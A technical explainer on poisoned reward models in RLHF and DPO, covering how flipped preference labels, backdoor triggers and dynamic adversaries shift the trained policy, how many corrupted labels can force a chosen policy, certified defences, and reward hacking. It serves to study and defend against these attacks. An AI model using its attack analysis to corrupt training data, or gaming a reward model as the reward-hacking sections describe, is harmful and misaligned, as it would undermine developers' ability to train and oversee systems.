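# Poisoned reward models: how corrupted feedback changes what an AI system learns, and what certified defences can guarantee

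## How a reward model trains a policy, and what poisoning and certification mean

A reward model is a computer model that scores an AI system's answers. Developers build it from people's judgements of such answers, then train the AI system to produce answers that score well. They rely on these judgements because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. Lambert's textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the resulting data a "proxy signal" for preferences that nobody can state exactly.

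Whoever supplies the judgements therefore has some influence over the system's behaviour. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data, which here mostly means corrupting those judgements. A certified defence is a procedure with a proof that no attack up to a stated size can do more than a stated amount of damage. How much a corrupted judgement affects behaviour, and whether a proof about scores also extends to behaviour, depend on the details of the training pipeline.

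### From preference pairs to a policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then sample two answers to the same prompt from that model, ask a person which is better, and train the reward model on many such preference pairs. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher. Researchers call this language model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution $\pi(y|x)$ over possible answers $y$ to each prompt $x$.

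The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two scores. Training the reward model means minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

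Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other one (the loser). The reward model's score for an answer $y$ is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers. The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The loss is small when the reward model gives high probability to the choices people actually made. Because the loss depends only on differences in scores, adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

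The same formula shows why a false label can affect training more than a true one. Suppose the reward model already scores the better answer two points higher. A correct label widens that gap, and the slope of the loss has a magnitude of 0.12. A flipped label narrows the gap, and the slope has a magnitude of 0.88, about seven times as large. The slope is steeper because the flipped label contradicts the model's current scores.

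With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers, over prompts $x$ drawn from a collection $P$. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. The penalty is included because the reward model learned from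 the earlier model's answers, so its scores are less trustworthy on very different answers.

Each training step adjusts the policy according to the advantage of each answer, which is the answer's reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. In a popular family of algorithms called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the developer samples several answers to one prompt and uses their mean reward as the average. If four answers score 1, 2, 4 and 5, the mean is 3 and the advantages are −2, −1, +1 and +2. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The effect of a score therefore depends on the group's mean, and the answer that scored 4 would become less likely if the mean were 6.

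A reward model trained on honest labels is still imperfect, and a policy optimised against it tends to exploit its errors. In reward hacking, the policy scores well on the reward but does badly at what the reward was meant to measure. Ono and colleagues report that the measured reward usually keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The problem is worse when preference data is scarce or when the policy has drifted away from the answers on which the reward model was trained. Reward hacking can happen without an attacker, whereas in poisoning someone chooses where the reward model will be wrong.

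### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, give its objective next to the ones above. Written as a loss, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

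This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the score $r_\theta(x,y)$ replaced by $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. This quantity is a reward implicit in the policy. An answer that the policy gives twice as often as the reference policy did has an implicit reward of $\beta \log 2$, and an answer whose probability has not changed has a reward of zero. A flipped label in DPO therefore affects the policy directly, because there is no separate reward model for the developer to test, repair or replace before the policy learns from it.

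### Where learned rewards are still in use

Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF alongside two alternatives. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. With rubric-based rewards, a language model judges an answer against a list of explicit criteria, and the developer combines the verdicts into one score, so the score is only as reliable as the judge. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) explains that preference-based reward models remain in use because they work almost anywhere, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need an outcome that a computer can check.

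Developers' reports from 2026 show that they differ in how much they still rely on learned rewards. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the remaining tasks, it replaced the conventional reward model, which gives a single learned score, with the policy itself, which judges answers using rubrics. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging along with its answers, though this still took a small set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026) describes another Chinese model, trained with rules and two kinds of learned reward model. The outcome reward models train the policy efficiently but are easier to hack, while the generative reward models, which are language models that assess an answer, are harder to hack but give noisier scores.

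The chipmaker NVIDIA has kept a full RLHF stage. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model is a large language model that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores and ranks them. The training data for that stage include HelpSteer3, a collection of annotated comparisons, and part of a public set of 140,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of different models. A reward model that reasons in words still depends on labels. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained one by rewarding it for matching the recorded preference ranking and helpfulness scores, so a false label would reward it for the wrong verdict. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), the company trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs, some public and some made in-house.

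Of these sources, only the rule-checked reward has no preference labels to poison, though an attacker could mount a different attack by tampering with an answer key or a test suite. With a rubric judge, the policy may never be trained directly on preference pairs, but the judge may have been trained on thousands of them, and even DeepSeek's version relies on some human annotation. The training algorithm alone does not determine whether poisoned preferences can affect the policy. Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it robust to preference poisoning under their assumptions about the attacker. But Ono and colleagues run a variant of GRPO against a reward model trained on preference pairs, so a false label can affect the policy through the reward model.

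### Who can corrupt the data, and how

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how an attacker can corrupt preference labels. The attacker can sign up as an annotator on a crowd-work site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, take a job with an outsourcing firm, or bribe existing annotators. Where ordinary users supply the feedback, the attacker can use fake accounts or malware on users' devices. The paper assumes that the attacker can flip only a limited number of labels, since accounts and bribes cost money, and cannot rewrite the answers being compared. Manual screening is a weak safeguard because a preference has no correct answer to check it against, so a reviewer cannot tell whether an odd label reflects sabotage or unusual taste.

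Poisoning is harder to detect when the data or the reward model comes from a third party. Developers often use third-party preference data and, as Sanderson and colleagues point out, cannot always verify its integrity. Some use a finished reward model from a third party. The data behind such a model is often unavailable, as Ono and colleagues note, so the developer has no labels to inspect.

The mildest corruption is random label noise, which comes from tired annotators, misread prompts and honest disagreement. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some of it, since it gives the weaker answer a chance of winning. If 80% of the labels on a topic favour the better answer, flipping one label in ten at random lowers that share to 74%, which weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it.

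An attacker who prepares a fixed poisoned dataset before training can do far more with fewer labels. Suppose the topic makes up a tenth of the data. The attacker can turn the 80% majority into a minority by flipping correct labels only within that topic, which takes a little over 3% of the whole dataset. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that is corrupt, therefore predicts little unless we also know where the corrupt examples are.

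Corruption can also affect a model's behaviour only on certain inputs. In a backdoor attack, the trained model behaves normally unless a prompt contains a particular trigger, in which case it produces what the attacker wanted. Ordinary tests can miss the attack because they don't contain the trigger. A backdoor is defined by the inputs that activate it, regardless of when the attacker acts, so it may be planted in a fixed dataset.

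A dynamic adversary, by contrast, watches training and chooses each corrupted example in response. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, argue that this fits systems that developers keep updating on fresh user feedback. In their model, each new data point has a fixed probability of coming from the attacker, who has seen all of the training so far. Few real attackers know that much, but the paper assumes it because a limit that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less. Earlier work had shown that dynamic attacks can be stronger than static ones, but the certificates that Bose and colleagues found in the literature covered only fixed datasets and backdoors.

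### What a certificate proves

Most defences are judged by how well they survive the attacks people have tried on them, which is evidence only about those attacks. When Wu and colleagues tested their new preference attacks on several leading defences built for other kinds of poisoning, none of the defences worked consistently. A certificate, by contrast, is a proven bound on the effect of every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

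A majority vote is the simplest example of certification. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers, and 70 prefer the first and 30 the second. Each vote that an attacker switches to the second answer narrows the lead by two, so after 19 switches the first answer still wins by 51 to 49, whichever votes the attacker chose. The certified radius, the largest corruption under which the decision provably stays the same, is therefore 19 votes.

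This example has the four parts of any certificate. The attack budget is 19 changed votes. The protected quantity is the winner of this one comparison. The assumptions are that the majority decides and that the attacker can change votes but not add any. The bound is that the winner does not change; in other certificates, the bound is a number, such as the largest possible rise in error.

Changing one part of a guarantee can change its whole meaning. If the attacker creates fake accounts instead of changing existing votes, the same 70 to 30 result withstands 39 added votes, but that doesn't mean the system is sturdier. Some budgets do not count data at all. Ono and colleagues certify the sign of an advantage against changes in the reward model's internal parameters, and a developer can't tell from that figure how many false labels it would take to cause such a change. Assumptions can also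 limit a result to simple cases. Bose and colleagues worked out their bounds for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, both much simpler than a language model. A bound can also be correct but useless, such as "at most 100% of answers will be harmful", which is true of every system. A weak bound doesn't prove that a damaging attack exists, because the proof may be loose.

For reward models, the most important part of a certificate is which quantity it protects. Suppose a developer could prove that no permitted attack shifts any score by more than a tenth of a point. That proof would cover only the scores. The policy's behaviour also depends on $\beta$ and on which answers training favours, so the developer would have to calculate separately how much a shift of that size could change it.

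## How a changed reward changes the policy that training aims at

Reinforcement learning against a reward model searches for the policy that maximises $J(\pi)$, the average score minus the KL penalty. That policy has an exact formula, so one can calculate how much it changes when the reward changes.

### A formula for the best policy

Take a single prompt $x$. The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so the objective for that prompt is

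$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Now define a policy $\pi^*$ that multiplies each answer's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

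The divisor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Put that into the objective and the reference policy cancels, which leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is a penalty for differing from $\pi^*$ and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give this derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit the formula to earlier work and build DPO on it.

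*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a belief update, with the reference policy as the starting belief and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. A poisoned reward is false evidence, and a smaller $\beta$ gives it more weight. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) applies the same formula to learned and verifiable rewards, so tampering with a test suite changes the optimal policy by the same rule as tampering with preference labels.

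Dividing the formula for one answer $a$ by the formula for another answer $b$ removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a|x)}{\pi^*(b|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b|x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Adding $d$ to the reward of answer $a$ alone multiplies the odds of $a$ relative to every other answer by $\exp(d/\beta)$. The other answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another. If the corruption raises the reward of every answer in a class by $d$, the odds of that class relative to the answers outside it grow by the same factor. This case is more realistic, since a reward model that has learned to favour a brand name will favour it in many wordings.

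### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, and their true rewards are 1 and 0. At $\beta=0.5$, the good answer has a weight of $0.9\times e^{2}=6.65$ and the bad one a weight of $0.1$, so the bad answer's share is $0.1/6.75$, or 1.5%. If corruption adds 2 to the bad answer's reward, its weight rises to $0.1\times e^{4}=5.46$ and its share to 45%.

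| $\beta$ | Factor $\exp(2/\beta)$ | Bad answer, true reward | Bad answer, corrupted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 6.3% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 1.5% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 0.0005% | 99.96% |

A small $\beta$ helps when the reward is uncorrupted, because it almost eliminates the bad answer, but it also lets a corrupted reward control the policy. Rafailov and colleagues used both of the lower values in their own DPO experiments, 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

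The bad answer becomes more likely than the good one when the corruption exceeds $1+\beta\log 9$. The 1 is the true gap in reward, and $\beta\log 9$ is the extra corruption needed because the reference policy favours the good answer nine to one. The threshold is 2.10 at $\beta=0.5$, so a corruption of 2 falls just short, and 1.22 at $\beta=0.1$. Below the threshold, a small $\beta$ protects very well. At $\beta=0.1$, a corruption of 0.5 leaves the bad answer with a probability of 0.07%, but a corruption of 1.5 raises it to 94%.

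Making an answer rare in the reference policy gives limited protection, because the extra reward needed to offset the rarity grows only with its logarithm. At $\beta=0.1$, an answer that the reference policy gives a billion times less often than the usual one becomes equally likely once its reward is about 2.1 higher than the usual answer's. A large enough reward can make any answer likely unless its reference probability is exactly zero.

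Under the Bradley-Terry model, the good answer's one-point lead in this example means that people prefer it in 73% of comparisons. To give the bad answer a one-point lead instead, an attacker must reduce that share to 27% by flipping 46 of every 100 labels on this pair, assuming the reward model is flexible enough to fit the pair on its own. The poisoned reward model then predicts only a mild preference for the bad answer, 73 to 27. The optimal policy amplifies this preference because it multiplies the reference odds by the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$, or the tenth power when $\beta=0.1$.

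As $\beta$ approaches zero, the steep switch becomes a jump. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses policies trained with no penalty, which always choose an action with the highest value. If two actions tie, an arbitrarily small bonus for one makes it the only best choice, and a policy that had picked the other switches completely, even though the highest achievable reward hardly changes. Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, removes the jump but sacrifices some reward. Small changes in the reward then cause correspondingly small changes in the policy.

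An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so the factor $\exp(d/\beta)$ applies here too. Adding 0.1 to one answer's reward can change its probability by at most 5 percentage points at $\beta=0.5$ and at most 24 points at $\beta=0.1$. The policy changes smoothly with the reward in both cases, but a small change in reward can have a large effect when $\beta$ is small.

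### Reward changes that leave behaviour alone

Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because $Z(x)$ grows by the same factor as each answer's weight. The amount can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model can therefore be wrong by thousands of points without affecting the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such shifts cannot be detected from preference data.

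In tasks with many steps, such as writing an answer token by token, rewards can also arrive along the way. Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change these rewards without changing the policy that training aims at. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) credits it to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. It gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose that $\gamma=1$, a prompt has a potential of 1, two successive partial answers have potentials of 3 and 2, and every finished answer has a potential of 0. The added rewards are then $+2$, $-1$ and $-2$, which sum to $-1$. They also sum to $-1$ on every other route from that prompt to a finished answer, so the change amounts to a constant per prompt.

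According to Skalse and colleagues, only three kinds of reward change preserve the ranking of all policies when training has no KL penalty: potential shaping, multiplying every reward by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. The third has no effect in text generation, because each token leads to exactly one next state.

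With a KL penalty, multiplying every reward by the same positive number can change the optimal policy. The formula for $\pi^*$ contains the reward only as $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. In the worked example, multiplying both corrupted rewards by 5 at $\beta=0.5$ raises the probability of the bad answer from 45% to 99.96%, even though the ranking stays the same. Judging the severity of a "two-point" corruption, or comparing the $\beta$ of two systems, therefore requires knowing the scale of their rewards.

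A small distance between two rewards does not guarantee similar behaviour either. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward and its negative can be arbitrarily close if the reward is small enough, yet they rank policies in opposite orders. A KL penalty reduces the difference in behaviour in that case, because rewards that are tiny relative to $\beta$ leave the policy near the reference policy whatever their sign.

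### How many corrupted labels force a chosen policy

An attacker can also use the formula in reverse, making a chosen policy $\pi^\dagger$ optimal by setting the reward to $\beta\log(\pi^\dagger/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. So every policy that gives some probability to each of the reference policy's answers, and to no others, is optimal for some reward, and the size of that reward is proportional to $\beta$. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies a similar attack on ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty. The attacker looks for the smallest change to the reward that makes a chosen deterministic policy the only optimal one. Such a change always exists if every policy visits every state.

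An attacker who can only contribute preference pairs has a harder task, because the learner must infer the attacker's desired reward from those pairs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of pairs that such an attacker must add to $\bar n$ honest ones. The analysis assumes that the attacker knows the environment completely and can find two answers with any desired difference in features. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights $\omega$. The policy is log-linear, meaning that an answer's log-probability is also a weighted sum of fixed features, with weights $\theta$, plus a normalising constant.

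For RLHF with one answer per prompt, the smallest sufficient number of added pairs satisfies

$$\hat n_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \le \left\lceil\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{\xi}\right\rceil, \qquad \xi\approx 0.278$$

Here $\omega^\dagger$ are reward weights for which the attacker's policy is optimal, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a term that keeps the learned weights small. Since $\omega^\dagger$ is proportional to $\beta$, halving $\beta$ cuts this bound by at least half, apart from rounding. For DPO they prove a bound in the other direction:

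$$\hat n_{\mathrm{DPO}} \ge \frac{\lambda}{\xi}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2 - \bar n$$

where $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the weights of the attacker's policy and the reference policy, and $\epsilon'$ is the permitted miss. From the two bounds, Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the attacker's policy moves away from the reference policy.

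That conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the DPO bound is vacuous when there is a lot of honest data. They acknowledge this, but argue that attackers usually want a policy very different from the reference policy. But with 10,000 honest pairs and $\lambda=1$, the two policies must be more than 53 units apart before the bound requires even one poisoned pair, and a single unit can already multiply the odds between two answers by about seven.

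The comparison also depends on what $\lambda$ multiplies. If both methods use the same features, substituting $\omega=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$ turns the DPO loss into the reward model's loss, except that $\lambda$ becomes $\lambda/\beta^2$. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO's regularisation is therefore a hundred times as strong as the reward model's. DPO's extra resistance comes from this stronger regularisation, and an RLHF developer could get the same resistance by raising $\lambda$.

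*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) provides the theory of a different attack, flipping existing labels, for log-linear DPO. In the earlier work on adding pairs, the terms that grow with the dataset are in upper bounds, which state how many pairs suffice, and the lower bound for DPO falls as the dataset grows. The earlier proofs therefore don't support the paper's summary of that work, which says that an attacker needs to add pairs in proportion to the size of the dataset.

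Their own central result is that flipping a label shifts the gradient of the loss (the vector of slopes that training follows) by a fixed amount. When the better answer leads by two points, the slope is 0.12 in one direction for a correct label and 0.88 in the opposite direction for a flipped one, a difference of 1. When neither answer leads, the slopes are 0.5 in opposite directions, and the difference is again 1. In DPO, the shift is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the policy's weights are.

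Shifts from several flips add up. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the honest loss at the weights of the attacker's policy. That policy becomes the optimum of the poisoned data exactly when the shifts sum to $-g^\dagger$. Each shift has a length of at most $2\beta$, so the attacker must flip at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ labels. For a fixed $g^\dagger$, a smaller $\beta$ raises this minimum, but $g^\dagger$ itself depends on $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ does not necessarily protect the developer.

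Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and $\|g^\dagger\|=20$. The attacker then needs at least 100 flips, and 100 suffice only if they all push in exactly the same direction. Yang and colleagues sharpen the bound by measuring how well the flips line up. If the longest shift is $B$ and no two shifts have a cosine larger than $\mu$ in magnitude, then no set of $K$ flips succeeds when

$$\|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

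With $B=0.2$ and $\mu=0.1$, this rules out every attack with up to 311 flips.

The resulting certificate protects against only one named policy. An attacker might need far fewer flips to reach another harmful policy that is closer to the honest one. When the test fails, deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

To check the theory, Yang and colleagues chose 7 of 50 comparisons to flip from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, and took the policy implied by those flips as the attacker's goal. The poisoned policy was a distance of 0.012 from the goal and 0.224 from the policy trained on honest labels. This supports the algebra, but it gives little evidence about how often an attacker could reach a goal chosen for its harm, because this goal was derived from flips and so was known to be reachable.

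Neural networks don't have fixed features. Yang and colleagues show that flipping a preference label still shifts the gradient by an exactly known amount, but that amount depends on the network's weights, so cancelling the gradient at the attacker's target policy no longer proves that training will end there. In RLHF with a linear reward model, each flip shifts the reward model's gradient by a fixed vector, but the policy is then trained on the poisoned reward in a separate stage.

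### What the optimum leaves out

The formula for $\pi^*$ assumes that the policy can choose any distribution over answers for each prompt, independently of the other prompts, and that training continues until no improvement remains. Neither assumption holds for language models. All prompts share one set of weights, so a corrupted reward on one prompt can change the answers to another. Developers also stop training after a limited number of steps, usually well short of the optimum.

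Stopping training early can prevent most of the damage. With a reward advantage of 2.1, the answer that starts out a billion times rarer than the usual one becomes as likely as the usual one at the optimum. But a policy that starts as the reference policy and samples only a few million answers will probably never produce it, and reinforcement learning scores only the answers that the policy produces.

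Yang, Xu and Lai's *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a follow-up on defences, takes the length of training into account. It assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region around the reference policy, partly because training runs are finite. For a version of DPO that discards the comparisons whose flips could matter most, it bounds the gap between attacked and honest training. The bound grows with the number of steps $T$ as $1-(1-\eta m)^T$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $m$ measures the curvature of the loss. If $\eta m=0.001$, the bound after 100 steps is below a tenth of its limit. The proof again covers only log-linear policies.

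Stopping training early can also leave a policy that produces a corrupted answer more often than the optimal policy would. If the corrupted answer is common and an even higher-scoring one is rare, the corrupted answer can gain probability at first and lose it only later in training.

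## How wrong rewards act during training

Training usually stops short of the optimum, so the released model depends on which answers gained probability along the way. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analysed this path for policy gradient methods, which include GRPO. It found that the effect of a wrong reward depends on how common the misjudged answer is and how its score compares with the other scores.

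### Probability times advantage

In their model, the policy assigns each answer $y$ a number $\ell(y)$, its logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to $e^{\ell(y)}$. Training changes the logits. The simplest case is that of orthonormal features, where a training step aimed at one answer doesn't directly move the logit of any other. Each logit then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\ell_t(y) = \pi_t(y)\,A_t(y), \qquad A_t(y) = r(y) - \sum_{z}\pi_t(z)\,r(z)$$

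where $t$ is training time and $A_t(y)$ is the advantage. Its sign sets the direction, and the answer's probability scales the speed. A rare answer moves slowly even if its reward is very high.

Suppose the policy gives a good answer G with probability 0.70, a bad answer B with probability 0.29 and another bad answer C with probability 0.01. Their true rewards are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The table shows how fast each logit changes at the start of training, with the true rewards and with one corrupted reward.

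| Rewards | Average reward | G's logit | B's logit | C's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.450 | +0.1050 | −0.1015 | −0.0035 |
| B raised to 0.9 | 0.682 | −0.0574 | +0.0632 | −0.0058 |
| C raised to 0.9 | 0.458 | +0.0994 | −0.1038 | +0.0044 |

Raising B's reward changes G's advantage from +0.15 to −0.082, even though G's own reward stays the same. Training now makes the good answer less likely. A developer who checked only the scores of good answers would find nothing wrong. Ono and colleagues assume that flipped advantage signs often cause reward hacking, so their method certifies those signs.

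Raising C's reward by the same amount has much less effect at first. G's logit grows about 22 times faster than C's. C's probability falls slightly because probabilities must add up to 1 and G's is rising so quickly.

The delay can be calculated exactly if G and the corrupted answer are the only two answers. Let $p$ be the corrupted answer's probability and $\Delta$ its lead in reward over G. The equation above gives $dp/dt = 2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$. With a lead of 0.3, a corrupted answer that starts at 29% reaches 50% after 6.4 units of training time. One that starts at 1% needs 180 units, and one that starts at one in a million needs 1.7 million. The training time needed grows roughly in proportion to the answer's rarity, whereas the extra reward needed at the optimum grows only with the logarithm of that rarity.

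Real answers share features, so each other answer $z$ also affects how fast the logit of $y$ changes. It contributes $\pi_t(z)A_t(z)$ multiplied by the overlap between its features and those of $y$. A corrupted score for one answer can therefore raise the logits of similar answers whose own scores were not corrupted, including rare ones.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on the growth of true reward. The most familiar harmful error gives a bad answer a higher score than the best one, which can lead to reward hacking. They also identify a less obvious error, which scores the bad answer above the policy's initial average but below the best answer. If the policy starts out more likely to give the bad answer than the best one, training can concentrate on the bad answer first and stay there for a long time. An attacker could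 use this to delay improvement without making the bad answer score highest. Without a KL penalty, the error would not change the optimal policy, but a training run of ordinary length could still end with the bad behaviour.

An error is usually benign if the wrong score is still below the average, because the answer keeps losing probability. In the example, raising B's reward only to 0.5 lifts the average to 0.566, so B's probability still falls. Even so, the error slows the growth of the gap between G's logit and B's to about a fifth of its original speed.

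Errors on improbable answers are also benign, at least for a while. Suppose the learned reward is wrong only on a set of answers $Z$, by at most $\Delta_Z$, and no feature vector is longer than $L$. Shang and colleagues prove that training on the wrong reward and training on the true one give policies within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other up to time $T$, provided that

$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta_Z\,e^{10L^2T}}$$

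Here $\pi_0(Z)$ is the initial probability of the whole set. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any one set of answers. The result holds even if training uses exact gradients, so it doesn't depend on rare answers going unsampled.

The exponential makes this guarantee short-lived. With $L=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and the largest possible error on a reward scale from −1 to 1, the set's initial probability must be below about one in two million for $T=1$ and below one in $10^{23}$ for $T=5$. The two-answer calculation shows that rarity can protect for far longer, but the general bound must also cover cases where a rare answer shares features with a common, well-rewarded one and becomes more likely along with it. The result applies to improbable answers to a given prompt and doesn't protect a prompt that is itself rare, such as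 one containing a backdoor trigger.

An error in the reward model can even speed up training, for example when a policy often gives a mediocre answer and very rarely gives the best one. Training on the true reward initially favours the mediocre answer, because its high probability outweighs its smaller advantage. The policy then gives that answer almost every time, so the gradient nearly vanishes and training stalls. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer the lowest score, training moves directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer starts out rare enough.

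The proven difference in training time is less dramatic as a ratio. If $q$ is the best answer's initial probability, training takes at least on the order of $q^{-14/13}$ with the true reward and at most on the order of $q^{-1}$ with the wrong one. When $q$ is one in a million, the first bound is only about three times the second, ignoring constants. The paper's simulations showed the same pattern with rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for the mediocre one and −1 for the rest, and the delay grew as the best answer's initial probability fell.

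Shang and colleagues state three simplifications in their theory: the policy's logits are weighted sums of fixed features, training follows the exact gradient, and there is only one prompt. The stalling result also assumes orthonormal features. If the best and mediocre answers have opposing features, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best answer. If their features are similar, the mediocre answer need not cause a delay.

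Experiments on language models partly support the theory. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. They also found cases where half credit worked well despite such a difference, so the initial success rates alone don't determine the outcome.

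Another experiment trained four language models against 13 reward models to test whether a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers predicted the improvement in true reward. Ignoring errors that the theory counts as benign usually improved the prediction, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer who finds that poisoning has lowered a reward model's accuracy by two points therefore can't infer how much the poisoning will harm the policy.

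### Drift away from the training data

So far the scores have been fixed numbers, some of them wrong. A learned reward model also tends to become less accurate as the policy moves away from the answers that people compared. Training then pushes the policy towards answers whose scores are too high. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the measured reward rises while the true reward falls.

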